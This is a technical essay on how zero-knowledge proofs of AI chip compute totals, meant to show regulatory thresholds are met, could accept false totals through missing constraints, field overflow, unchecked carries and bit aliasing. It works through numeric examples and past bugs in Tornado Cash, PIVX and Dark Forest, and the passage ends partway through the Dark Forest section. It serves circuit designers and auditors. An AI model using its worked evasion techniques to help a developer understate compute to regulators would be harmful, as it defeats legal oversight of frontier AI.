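# Under-constrained circuits and field overflow: how a false compute total could pass a zero-knowledge threshold proof

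## What a compute threshold proof would claim, and what makes a proof false

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea came from complexity theory, and engineers have turned it into working software over roughly the past decade. Most of that software serves blockchains, where it hides payment details or lets a computer check a large batch of transactions with little computation. A compute threshold proof would apply the same method to AI regulation. The owner of many AI chips would be the prover, a regulator would be the verifier, and the statement would be that the chips' total computation is at or below a legal limit. The regulator would not see any individual chip's figure.

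An owner who is over the limit could produce a proof that the regulator's software accepts if the designer leaves out one of the equations behind the proof, or if the total exceeds the largest number the arithmetic can hold and starts again from zero. Auditors have found both kinds of fault in systems built for other purposes.

### The claim

Suppose a regulator sets a limit T and a company declares N chips. Each chip keeps a counter, a running record of the computation it has done, and signs it at the end of the period with a key that only that chip holds. The company then proves that there are numbers c₁ to c_N for which all of the following hold:

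- chip 1 signed c₁ for this period, chip 2 signed c₂, and so on;
- c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N = S;
- S ≤ T.

The regulator sees T, the list of chips and the proof. The counters and their sum S stay with the company.

Researchers have proposed zero-knowledge proofs for compute rules, but no company or regulator has publicly reported running one of this kind, and today's chips lack the trustworthy usage records it would need. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, report that commercial GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, have no tamper-evident record of their use. Even NVIDIA's H100, a high-end data-centre chip, has no sealed log, and whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. As a substitute, they test sending a chip timed puzzles and inferring from the delay how busy it is, which they offer as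 a heuristic and not as proof. Zero-knowledge methods cannot correct for forged counters, since the proof would correctly establish that the forged numbers add up to less than T. Even with accurate counters, the proof can still fail.

### The limits in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part). The text consolidated on 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still gives that figure and requires the Commission to change it as the technology advances. Training with more than 10²³ operations is only one sign that a model is general-purpose at all, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

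American state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. California's statute uses this figure (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*), as does New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed a similar act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the heaviest duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, has the same threshold, but its sponsors were still rewriting it in late November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Few models have exceeded 10²⁶ so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on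 Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

All of these limits apply to the training of one model, but a sum over chips counts all the work the chips did. A total below 10²⁵ across every chip a company has used, counted from the start of training, would be more than enough to show that the model is under the limits. A company that also serves millions of users would soon exceed that total on ordinary traffic, so it would need counters that separate training from other work. What counts as training is not obvious either. The EU includes the generation of synthetic training data, according to the recital at ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and the state laws include any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model.

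A false total could let a developer avoid legal duties that apply above a compute threshold. In the EU, a provider over the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service. In New York, a developer over the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If its revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit for the same large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

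A false total would help a developer more under the three state laws than in Europe. The European threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can still classify a model below it as risky based on its capabilities. In the three states the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier developer, so a developer who appears to be under it would seem to have no frontier developer duties.

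The penalties give a rough idea of why a developer might submit a false compute total. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In California, a developer that breaks the law could face fines of $1 million per violation (Bloomberg Government, *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, 2025). In Europe, a provider can also be fined just for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The first such requests, on 29 August 2026, concerned safety, training data and copyright, not compute totals.

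That threat only works if somebody can show that the answer was wrong. Erben and colleagues say the Act leaves unclear how to verify compliance, and they treat checking declared totals as a separate problem from finding undeclared training runs. A threshold proof could help check declared totals, but it would not reveal chips that the company never put on the list. California's technology department must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

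### A circuit small enough to check by hand

Proof software works on equations, so the designer must turn the statement into a set of equations. Each equation is called a constraint, and the whole set is called the circuit. The prover supplies values to satisfy the constraints, and these values, many of them secret, are called the witness.

A prover might want to prove the statement "I know two factors of 35, both greater than 1". The number 35 is public. The witness is a = 5 and b = 7, and the obvious constraint is a × b = 35.

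That constraint is too weak because most proof systems work in a prime field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at p. Many deployed systems use a prime of 77 digits, but this example uses 101. In that field, 2 × 68 = 136, which wraps around to 136 − 101 = 35. A prover could therefore satisfy the constraint with 2 and 68, even though neither is a factor of 35.

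The fix is a range check, a group of constraints that force a value to lie between two bounds. To keep a between 2 and 9, the designer has the prover supply three more values x, y and z, and requires that a − 2 = x + 2y + 4z. A further constraint, x × (x − 1) = 0, forces x to be 0 or 1, and similar constraints do the same for y and z. With a matching check on b, the product can't exceed 81, which is below 101, so the equation means the same thing in the field as in ordinary arithmetic.

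The circuit now has soundness, the property that no false statement can get an accepted proof, though in practice cryptographers allow a negligible chance of failure. It lacks completeness, the property that every true statement can get an accepted proof. For example, 22 has the factors 2 and 11, but 11 is outside the range, so an honest prover who knows both factors still cannot produce an accepted proof.

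### Computed but not constrained

Many operations that take one line in an ordinary program take many constraints to compute directly in a circuit. For example, to show that X is not zero, a designer usually asks the prover for a second number H and adds the constraint X × H = 1, which no H can satisfy when X is zero. Programmers call a value supplied this way a hint. The prover's software can compute it by any method outside the circuit, and the constraint then checks it.

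Suppose the user of the factor program types in n and one factor a, and the software divides n by a to get b. The circuit contains both range checks, but the programmer forgot the constraint a × b = n.

Suppose a tester tries n = 35 and a = 5. The software computes b = 7, and the verifier correctly accepts. A careful tester also tries a false statement, say n = 37, which is prime. With a = 5, the software divides in the field and gets b = 68 (5 × 68 = 340, which is 37 after three restarts). The range check on b rejects 68, so the test passes again. The tester could try every n and every a and see the right answer each time, because the honest software always sets b to n divided by a and so never breaks the missing constraint.

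With n = 37, a dishonest prover can ignore the honest software, skip the division and write down a = 5 and b = 7. Both values are in range and no constraint ties them to 37, so the verifier accepts a proof that a prime number has two factors. To catch this, a tester has to choose the witness as an opponent would, without relying on the program that normally fills it in. Nobody can try every possibility when the field's prime has 77 digits.

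Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) call this fault "assigned but not constrained" in *SoK*, a survey of 141 vulnerabilities in deployed proof systems and their tools. They illustrate the correct pattern with a circuit that takes a square root as a hint and then checks that the root times itself gives the original number. Without that check, any number would pass as the root. Even with it, the circuit accepts two answers, since in the field of 101 both 5 and 96 have the square 25. That is harmless if the statement was "this is a square root of 25", but it is a soundness fault if the designer meant only the smaller root. A threshold circuit would have the same fault if its software added up the counters correctly and put S into the witness, but no constraint tied S to the counters.

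Of the 141 vulnerabilities in the survey, 124 broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and 3 exposed secrets. The circuit was at fault in 99 cases, and 95 of those circuits were under-constrained, meaning that they accepted witnesses the designer had meant to exclude. Security audits found most of the circuit faults, so the counts partly reflect what auditors look for, and many of the reports include no demonstration that an attacker could have used the fault. Still, one would expect soundness faults to predominate, because testing cannot reach them. Honest users complain about completeness faults when they are refused, but they never run into soundness faults.

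### Why the proof carries no trace

A dishonest witness that satisfies the constraints produces a valid proof. The proof correctly establishes that some witness satisfies the constraints, but those constraints express a weaker statement than the one the verifier believes was proved.

The verifier cannot tell a proof built on a false total from one built on a true total, because the proof is designed to reveal nothing about the witness except that it exists. In the factor example, anyone can tell that the claim is false because 37 is public and prime. The public part of a compute proof would be a list of chips and a limit, which are the same whether or not the company is over the limit. Chaliasos and colleagues note that secrecy can make it hard to tell whether an attack has happened. When they wrote, nobody had publicly disclosed a malicious attack on a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs,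 but that changed with thefts in 2026. Adding the missing constraint later would protect only new proofs. Finding out which old proofs were false would require the secret witnesses or some outside record to check the claims against.

As a stopgap, blockchain operators can let only approved parties make proofs, which reduces the number of people who could exploit a fault. A regulator could not use this approach, because the chip owner has to be the prover and is also the one party with a reason to cheat.

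### Where a fault can sit

The circuit is the first place to look for faults. The survey lists 99 in circuits and 6 in the compilers that translate a designer's code into equations. If a compiler drops a constraint, it leaves the same gap as if the designer had forgotten it.

The verifier's program can also be wrong. It runs a fixed series of mathematical checks on each proof, and if the programmer omits one or implements it incorrectly, a prover may be able to get a false statement accepted even though the circuit is correct. The survey counts 23 faults in the proof system itself, including faults on both the prover's and the verifier's side.

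The remaining 13 were in the software around the proof, which feeds it public values and acts on the result. To reduce computation, many designers move some checks, including range checks, out of the circuit and into this software, and the proof is then safe only if the software performs them. For a compute rule, this software would be the regulator's system, which would have to confirm that the list of chips in the proof matches the register, that the limit is the legal one, and that the proof covers this period and is not last year's resubmitted.

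## A worked threshold circuit and the ways its total can wrap

Of the three things a chip owner would have to prove, the signatures need the most constraints, while the sum and the comparison with the limit need only a few. Those few can give a wrong answer even when every chip reports correctly, because the total can wrap around the prime p.

### The circuit

"Less than" has no meaning for numbers that wrap around, so a designer cannot write S ≤ T as an equation. Designers usually compute the difference d = T − S instead and use a range check to confirm that d is small. If S is at or below T, d lies between 0 and T. If S is slightly above T, d is negative, which in the field means a number just below p, so the range check rejects it.

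Suppose each of the N counters is a whole number below 2ᵏ and the limit T is a whole number below 2ᵐ. The circuit needs four groups of constraints:

1. For each chip i, the prover supplies k bits, and a range check like the one in the factor example keeps cᵢ between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1. This is a k-bit check.
2. S = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N.
3. d = T − S.
4. An m-bit check keeps d between 0 and 2ᵐ − 1.

An owner under the limit can always satisfy these constraints, since d is then at most T and fits in m bits. The sizes of N, k, m and p determine whether an owner over the limit can also satisfy them.

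### The condition that rules out a wrap

The constraints hold in the field, so they guarantee only that c₁ + … + c_N + d and T differ by a multiple of p. The regulator needs the two to be equal as integers.

Each counter is at most 2ᵏ − 1, so the counters add up to at most N(2ᵏ − 1). The difference d is at most 2ᵐ − 1. If these two maximums together come to less than p, then c₁ + … + c_N + d lies between 0 and p − 1, and so does T. Two numbers in that span that differ by a multiple of p must be the same number. Hence the true total is T − d, and since d cannot be negative, the total is at most T. The condition is

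N(2ᵏ − 1) + 2ᵐ ≤ p.

*Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (Coglio, McCarthy and Smith, 2023) sets the same kind of condition for a circuit that adds two n-bit numbers. The prime must have at least n + 2 bits, or the addition could wrap. Software that checks circuits relies on this step too. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) goes from "this expression is 0 modulo p" to "this expression is 0", which is valid only when the expression is too small to be any other multiple of p.

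### A field small enough to follow by hand

Take p = 101 again, with four chips, 4-bit counters (k = 4), a limit of 20 and a 5-bit check on d (m = 5). The condition holds, since 4 × 15 + 32 = 92, which is below 101. If the true readings are 12, 10, 9 and 5, the total is 36 and the owner is over the limit. Then d is 20 − 36 = −16, which is 85 in the field. Five bits can represent at most 31, so the owner cannot produce a proof.

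Suppose the designer leaves out the 4-bit checks on the readings. The owner can then enter 86 in place of the 5. In this field 86 acts as −15, because 86 + 15 = 101, which wraps to 0. The sum becomes 12 + 10 + 9 + 86 = 117, which wraps to 16, so d is 4 and passes the 5-bit check. As RareSkills' *Range Proof* explains, every element above p/2 acts as a negative number, and the private currency Monero uses range proofs to keep such values out of its sums. One unchecked reading is enough, however many chips there are, because the owner can choose a value that brings the sum down to the desired figure.

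The 4-bit checks are necessary because, although a 4-bit counter cannot hold 86, only a constraint stops the owner from entering it. Chaliasos and colleagues attribute 25 of their 99 circuit faults to missing constraints on the inputs of a reusable component. Developers sometimes omit these constraints because they assume that whoever uses the component will check its inputs. Several deployed comparison circuits lacked them.

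The check can also look present when it is missing. In Circom, a widely used language for writing circuits, an `assert` statement runs in the prover's software and adds nothing to the circuit. *Common Circom Pitfalls and How to Dodge Them, Part 1*, by the auditing firm zkSecurity, gives the example of a circuit with two inputs that must each be 0 or 1. When the second input is 42, the software stops with the same error whether the rule is written as a constraint or as an assertion. With the assertion, however, the circuit has one constraint instead of two, and a dishonest prover can delete the assertion.

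The width of the check on d matters just as much. With the four 4-bit checks back in place and T still 20, these are the false totals that get through:

| Check on d | Largest d allowed | N(2ᵏ − 1) + 2ᵐ | Totals over the limit that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 31 | 92 | none |
| 6 bits | 63 | 124 | 58, 59 and 60 |
| 7 bits | 127 | 188 | all, from 21 to 60 |

With 7 bits the check covers the whole field, so it excludes nothing. The true total of 36 gives d = 85, which fits in 7 bits, so the owner passes with genuine readings. The 6-bit mistake is harder to notice. A tester who tried totals just over the limit would see every total from 21 to 57 correctly refused, and would find the fault only with chips running near full capacity.

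A circuit can also become unsafe when the list of chips grows. With the 5-bit check and six chips, all at their maximum of 15, the total is 90. The difference is −70, which is 31 in the field, so it passes. Five chips break the condition (5 × 15 + 32 = 107) but are still safe while T is 20, because a false total passes only when S + d reaches T + p. This safety depends on T, so if the regulator later lowered the limit to 5, five chips with full counters could pass with a total of 75. The designer should therefore apply the condition to the largest N and m that the rule will ever allow, and the circuit or the regulator's software should reject a longer list.

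### Honest readings in a small field

Primes used in practice are much larger than 101, but some are still too small for a compute total. One is BabyBear, which NVIDIA's *Prime Field Constants* gives as 2,013,265,921, or 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1. Numbers in its field fit in a 32-bit word, so processors handle them quickly. According to Nethermind's *proof of concept formal verification of sp1 zk chips*, proof systems commonly use BabyBear, and SP1's circuits did at the time of that work. SP1 is a zkVM, a fixed circuit that proves that any program written for a given processor design ran correctly.

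Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations. That is far more than BabyBear can hold, so the designer counts in units of 10¹⁵ operations. The limit becomes 1,000,000,000 units, which fits in 30 bits. The company has 1,000 chips, and each has done 3,000,000 units, about five weeks' work for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The true total is 3,000,000,000 units, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit.

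In the field, the total of 3,000,000,000 becomes 3,000,000,000 − 2,013,265,921 = 986,734,079. Subtracting this from the limit of 1,000,000,000 leaves 13,265,921, which passes the 30-bit check. The signatures are genuine and each reading passes its 22-bit check, so the owner gets an accepted proof without altering any number. The designer could have foreseen this by checking whether the largest possible total plus the range of the 30-bit check stays below the prime. Here that sum is 1,000 × 4,194,303 + 1,073,741,824, or about 5.3 billion, while the prime is about 2 billion.

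The circuit would correctly reject a total of 1.5 × 10²⁴, but it would accept any total between about 1.94 × 10²⁴ and 3.01 × 10²⁴. An owner slightly over the limit could therefore pass by doing more computation. Even unmodified software would produce the false proof, so an owner might submit one without knowing it.

### Splitting numbers into limbs

The standard fix is to split each number into limbs, which are its digits in a large base. With a base of 2¹⁶ = 65,536, the reading 3,000,000 has a high limb of 45 and a low limb of 50,880, since 45 × 65,536 + 50,880 = 3,000,000. The circuit adds the limbs column by column. For 1,000 chips with this reading, the low column sums to 50,880,000 and the high column to 45,000, both far below p.

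As in school addition, the low column has to carry into the high one. The prover supplies a low limb of 24,064 and a carry of 776, and the circuit checks that 50,880,000 = 24,064 + 776 × 65,536. Adding the carry to the high column gives 45,776. The limit's high limb is only 15,258, so the total is too large. The circuit detects this by subtracting the total from the limit, limb by limb with a borrow. The final high limb is negative and fails its 16-bit check.

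Every number the prover supplies needs its own range check, including the carry. If the designer checks the total's two limbs but not the carry, the total can wrap again. The owner can supply a low limb of 24,063, a high limb of 15,056 and a carry equal to −29,944 in the field. Both column equations hold, and the limbs encode 986,734,079, the same false total as before. With 1,000 chips the true carry is never more than 999, so a 10-bit check, which allows 0 to 1,023, prevents this.

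Deployed systems have carry checks of this kind. Starknet, a blockchain network, works with 252-bit numbers, which its proof system splits into 28 limbs of 9 bits each. According to Starknet's *add opcode*, adding two of these numbers produces a carry of 0 or 1 in each column, and the constraint carry × (carry − 1) = 0 allows only those values. When a circuit adds three numbers at once, the carry can also be 2, so the circuits in *Sable* (2026), a proof system for checking the output of large language models, use k(k − 1)(k − 2) = 0 for a carry k in those additions.

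Multiplication makes the columns larger, but the reasoning is the same. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) is a machine-checked proof about circuits that use 9-bit limbs in the field of 2³¹ − 1. It includes showing that each column, written as an ordinary whole number, stays below the prime. With 28 limbs, no column of a product can exceed 28 × 511², about 7.3 million, so equations that hold in the field also hold for whole numbers.

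Checking every column by hand gets tedious when a circuit strings many operations together, so engineers automate it. Aztec Labs, which develops a private blockchain, has a library called Bigfield that tracks an upper bound for every limb as the circuit is built. According to Veridise (2025), which audited the library, it reduces the inputs first whenever the bounds show that the next step might overflow. This only works if the code enforces the bounds. Zellic, another auditing firm, reported a critical finding that a multiplication routine in the library relied on its caller to limit two results to 118 bits, and the caller's range check could be ineffective.

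A company could avoid writing limb arithmetic by expressing the sum as an ordinary program and proving it with a zkVM, whose designers have already written that arithmetic. The total could still be wrong in two ways. First, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), the zkVM's circuit has to rebuild 32-bit arithmetic from field operations, usually from byte-sized limbs checked against a table, and each rebuilt operation can silently differ from the real processor's. Second, the program itself can overflow even if the zkVM is correct, because a real 32-bit addition wraps at 2³² = 4,294,967,296 and the zkVM reproduces that behavior. A program that added up 5,000,000,000 units in a 32-bit variable would get 705,032,704, which is under the limit, and the proof would be valid. To prevent this, the programmer has to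 use wider variables or an addition that stops on overflow.

### Large fields

The BN254 prime, used in many deployed systems, is 254 bits long. Suppose 2²⁰ chips, a little over a million, each have a 64-bit counter. Their total is below 2⁸⁴. A limit of 10²⁶ single operations is below 2⁸⁷, so one side of the condition is below 2⁸⁸ and the other is above 2²⁵³. Honest readings could wrap only with more than 2¹⁸⁹ chips.

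The counter inside the chip could still overflow. On a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 64-bit counter of single operations would fill up in about five hours. If it then restarted at 0, the chip would sign a false reading that no circuit could correct. Counting in millions of operations would make the counter last more than 500 years.

A large field also doesn't prevent a reading such as 86 in the small example, because the owner can choose a negative number of the right size however large p is. Each counter therefore still needs its 64-bit check, which at one constraint per bit takes about 67 million constraints for a million chips. Table lookups reduce this work, but a designer might still want to drop the checks.

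Private digital currencies face the same two risks when they add up hidden amounts. In 2026, coins created on the Liquid Network got past such a range check. Zellic's *The value-balance mechanism*, an assessment of the private blockchain Penumbra, requires that the balance include no unconstrained value that an attacker controls and that it not overflow. It refers readers to the Zcash protocol specification for a fuller treatment of the simplest case, a single currency.

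Zcash hides amounts in commitments, which are sealed values that anyone can add without opening them. In its Sapling transactions, the network checks that the money going in equals the money coming out, but only up to a multiple of a large prime. Zcash's designers rule out a wrap by limiting how large the sum can be. A range check limits every hidden amount to 64 bits. A transaction can be at most 2 megabytes, and each input takes at least 352 bytes and each output at least 948, so there can be at most 5,681 inputs and 2,109 outputs. The inputs minus the outputs and the public balance therefore total between about −3.9 × 10²² and 1.05 × 10²³. The prime has 76 digits, so the only multiple of it in that range is 0.

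This is the condition derived above, with inputs and outputs in place of chips. The limit on N comes from a rule outside the circuit, the maximum transaction size. Orchard, a later version of Zcash's private payments, also explicitly limits each transaction to 65,535 hidden transfers, although the size limit already made this redundant. A compute regulator could similarly limit the number of chips per proof.

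### Where a free value can enter when chips sign their counters

Even if the field is large, the condition holds and every counter has its 64-bit check, an owner who could enter any reading could still understate the total by entering zeros instead of negative numbers. Only the signatures prevent this, and only if each number in the sum is the one the chip signed.

A chip signs bytes. It puts its counter into a message along with, for example, its serial number and the period, hashes the message to a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint. The circuit recomputes the hash from the bytes and checks the signature, while a separate part of the circuit adds up field elements. If no constraint connects the two parts, the owner can give the hash the real bytes and give the sum whatever number is convenient. Both parts are then satisfied. For a 64-bit counter in eight bytes b₀ to b₇, lowest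 first, the missing constraint is

cᵢ = b₀ + 256b₁ + 256²b₂ + … + 256⁷b₇,

where b₀ to b₇ are the same variables that enter the hash, and each has a check that keeps it between 0 and 255.

A gap like this can open when software takes a properly constrained value out of the circuit for a calculation and returns it without those constraints. Chaliasos and colleagues call this the boomerang issue. It could happen in a threshold circuit if the software unpacked the signed message outside the circuit and passed the counter back in as a new witness value.

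*Sable* tests its hashing circuit against this substitution with a forged witness, in which a message word in the input rows differs from the word that the hashing rows read. To prevent the substitution, the row that produces a word records the word's label, its four bytes and the number of times other rows will read it. Each reading row records the same label and bytes with an opposite entry, and the constraints require all the entries to cancel. A changed byte leaves an entry that nothing cancels. The hash reads each message word seven times, so a threshold circuit could add the counter to its sum through an eighth read of the same record.

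The link can also fail when the constraint is present but the bytes or bits are ambiguous. Suppose the signed message is one field element x, with the counter in its lowest bits and other data above. To extract the counter, the prover supplies the bits of x and the circuit checks that they represent x. In the field of 101 elements, seven bits can represent any number up to 127, so every x from 0 to 26 has two valid sets of bits, the bits of x and the bits of x + 101. If x is 12 and the counter is the lowest four bits, the honest bits are 0001100 and the counter is 12. The bits of 113 are 1110001, which also satisfy the constraint but make the counter 1. Four chips that each report 12 have a total of 48, but with the second set of bits their total is 4. The 4-bit checks do not catch this, because 1 is a valid 4-bit number.

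In BN254 this happens when a circuit splits a field element into 254 bits. By zkSecurity's calculation, elements up to about 7 × 10⁷⁵, roughly a third of the field, have a second set of bits. For an element x, these are the bits of x + p. Their lowest 64 bits differ from those of x, so the circuit would read a different counter value. If the circuit also took the chip's serial number from the upper bits and checked it against the register, it would normally reject the second reading, because those bits change too. If the upper bits held only a random value, the circuit would accept it.

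The repair is to constrain the bits, read as a whole number, to be at most p − 1. Circom's standard library calls this check AliasCheck and includes it in the "strict" versions of its conversion circuits. These versions are written for 254 bits, so a designer who switches to another prime may have to change them. The library's comparison circuit avoids the problem with an assertion that stops compilation for numbers of more than 252 bits. The assertion is safe here because the size is fixed before any prover is involved.

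The designer could also avoid the ambiguity by keeping the counter as a separate 64-bit part of the message, since 64 bits cannot represent a number as large as p. RareSkills gives the example of a 4-bit conversion with 17 as input, which the circuit rejects instead of converting to 1. Small fields need a similar rule for limbs. *ZK-ACE* (2026), a design for authorising blockchain transactions, splits a 64-bit number into limbs of 30, 30 and 4 bits, with a constraint on each. It splits a 32-byte string into eight 31-bit limbs and one 8-bit limb. Without the limit on the last limb, a string would no longer have a unique form.

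Checking the signature brings limbs back even in a large field, because signature schemes do arithmetic modulo their own primes. When the proof's field cannot hold such numbers, as in the case described in zkSecurity's *Audit of Linea's gnark std*, the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder as limbs, and the circuit checks them against the original number. Both need range checks, or a prover might be able to satisfy the equation with a wrong remainder. *zk-DEAP* (2026), a protocol for adding up encrypted contributions, also needs a range check, on a smaller scale. Its signature equation and its proof wrap at different primes, so the prover supplies the number of times the signature equation wrapped, and the circuit range-checks that count. Without a limit, a dishonest prover could pick a count that made the equation hold for a false value.

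The double reading can also occur outside the circuit, when the verifier handles public values. SECBIT's *the input aliasing bug caused by a contract library of zksnarks* (2019) describes blockchain programs that recorded a number from each accepted proof so that nobody could use it twice. The proof check reduced that number modulo p, but the programs stored it unreduced, so someone could add p to the number and submit an old proof again as new. SECBIT traced the fault to 2017 sample code by Christian Reitwiessner, who created Solidity, the language the programs were written in. A regulator who records a serial number from each compute proof to stop a company from resubmitting last year's would have the same problem. The regulator's software can prevent it by rejecting any public value of p or more before checking the proof.

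## Early documented bugs: Tornado Cash, PIVX and Dark Forest

Developers have made mistakes of this kind in working software. The earliest well-documented examples include two from 2019, in Tornado Cash and PIVX, which held people's money, and one in the online game Dark Forest.

### Tornado Cash: a hash that could be anything

Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides the link between a payment's sender and its recipient. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a program on the blockchain and later withdraws it to a new address. The withdrawal includes a proof that the user made one of the deposits, but the proof doesn't reveal which one. The program arranges the deposits in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one number, the root, remains. To withdraw, the user proves that they know the secret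 to a deposit that hashes up to that root.

The circuit recomputed the hashes with MiMC, a template from circomlib, Circom's standard library. Some Circom operators only assign a value to a variable, while others also add a constraint. The line in the template that output the hash used an operator that only assigned the value. The prover's software always computed the correct hash, but no constraint required the output to equal it.

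To see what this allowed, take a toy hash of x and y, x² + 3y modulo 101, with deposits 5 and 9. The root is 25 + 27 = 52. Someone who never deposited anything claims to own 8, next to the genuine 9. Honest software computes 64 + 27 = 91, which doesn't match the root, so it cannot make a proof. Without the constraint on the output, a dishonest prover can write 52 there, and every other equation still holds. In Tornado Cash, an outsider could have withdrawn 0.1 ETH at a time until the pool was empty. Chaliasos and colleagues print the faulty line and its repair, which changes one operator.

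Kobi Gurkan, a cryptography engineer, found the fault, according to Zokyo's *MiMC Hash*. The Tornado Cash developers then exploited it in their own contract, and the address of their 2019 announcement contains the words "got hacked by us". The project's README, *Tornado mixer*, had warned users in July 2019 that cryptographers had not yet extensively audited MiMC or the other tools, and that these might be vulnerable. It put the size of the circuit at 22,617 constraints, all of which an auditor might have had to read to notice that one was missing. The security firm Trail of Bits later released a program that warns about assignments without constraints, and its *It pays to be Circomspect* (2022) claims that the program would have found this fault.

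If a threshold circuit does not constrain the hash's output, the owner can keep the hash that the chip signed, along with its signature, and set the counter in the message to zero. The zero passes its range check, and the hashed bytes still match the sum because both contain the same zero. Because the circuit uses one hash template for every chip, the missing constraint would let the owner falsify every chip's reading. If the regulator's register of chips were a Merkle tree, the owner could also pass off keys it made itself as those of registered chips.

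Anyone can count Tornado Cash's deposits and withdrawals, so a theft would eventually have left too few coins in the pool for every honest user to withdraw. Chaliasos and colleagues note that counterfeiting inside a hidden pool can stay undetected as long as no more coins leave the pool than entered it. A false compute total would not have even this limit, because it involves no pool of coins that could run out.

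### PIVX: one coin with several serial numbers

Zerocoin is a protocol for private payments that the cryptographer Matthew Green and his students at Johns Hopkins University designed in 2013. A user mints a coin by publishing a commitment to a secret serial number. To spend the coin, the user reveals the serial number and proves that it belongs to one of the minted coins, without revealing which one. The network records the number and rejects any later spend that reuses it. The cryptocurrency PIVX introduced its own version in late 2017.

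The commitment's arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, the order of its group. If that order were 101, the serial numbers 12 and 113 would produce the same commitment, so a proof that worked for one would work for the other. But the network checks its list of spent coins by comparing whole numbers, so it treats 12 and 113 as different. Someone who had already spent coin 12 could spend it again as 113 and then as 214. SECBIT described the same mistake in Ethereum programs that year.

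The missing check was a 256-bit limit on the serial number. Binance's *zerocoin flaws*, a history of the protocol's failures, explains that the library stored serial numbers in a type that could hold more than 256 bits, while the check on the coin's signature covered only the last 256 bits. Attackers could therefore spend coins that nobody had minted. Other users did not lose their coins, but the supply could grow faster than PIVX's rules allowed.

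Attackers exploited this fault. Veil, another project that relied on Zerocoin, dates the discovery of the attack to 3 March 2019 in *the libzerocoin exploit, security measure, and the future* (2019) and calls it the "wrapped serial exploit". The PIVX team found invalid blocks and traced them to the flaw. It switched Zerocoin off and disclosed the attack on 6 March. Holders could still spend their existing coins, but only publicly, with an ordinary digital signature in place of the anonymous proof.

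In April the team behind another currency, Zcoin, discovered an unrelated flaw in one of the library's cryptographic proofs. PIVX's *New libzerocoin Vulnerability* states that nobody used this flaw to attack PIVX, because Zerocoin was already disabled there.

Chaliasos and colleagues found that nobody had disclosed a malicious attack, but they studied SNARKs, a newer family of proofs that are very short and quick to check. Their finding doesn't cover PIVX, whose Zerocoin proofs are of an older kind. Even for SNARKs, the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that none happened. zkSecurity notes that nobody knows whether anyone exploited a counterfeiting flaw that Zcash once had.

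A company could lower its compute total by counting one chip's reading twice and leaving out a busier chip. Suppose it has one chip that did 3,000,000 units of work and one that did none, and the rule requires two signed readings with different serial numbers. The company submits the idle chip's reading under its real serial number and again under that number plus p. Inside the circuit both numbers are the same field element, so the one signature is valid for both, and the total is zero. The trick fails if the regulator's software compares each serial number, as a whole number, with a register of chips. It could work if the company were allowed to keep its list of chips secret and the software checked only that no number appeared twice.

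A circuit can contain the same fault. In Aztec 2.0, an earlier payment system from the makers of Bigfield, each hidden coin had a position in a tree, and the circuit derived a marker from that position to show that the coin was spent. The position was supposed to be a 32-bit number, but the circuit did not enforce this. According to 0xPARC's *ZK Bug Tracker*, a community list of known faults, a user could spend the same coin repeatedly by choosing longer numbers whose first 32 bits matched the true position, since each one produced a new marker. Aztec's own team found the fault, and the fix was a 32-bit check.

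StealthDrop, a 0xPARC program for giving away tokens, used the claimant's signature as the marker. In the common ECDSA signature scheme, one key can sign the same message in many valid ways, so one person could claim repeatedly without using an oversized number. A regulator should therefore not identify a reading by its signature, but could use the chip's serial number and the period, both of fixed length and inside the signed message.

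### Dark Forest: comparing numbers of unknown size

Dark Forest is a strategy game that runs on a blockchain. Version 0.3 had a circuit meant to check that a number lay between a negative and a positive bound, using circomlib's comparison circuit, LessThan. LessThan works only for inputs up to a stated number of bits, and the game's circuit did not check their length. The cryptographer Daira Hopwood identified this weakness.

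To compare two n-bit numbers a and b, LessThan computes a + 2ⁿ − b and splits the result into n + 1 bits. If both inputs fit in n bits, which LessThan does not check, the top bit is 0 when a is smaller than b and 1 otherwise.

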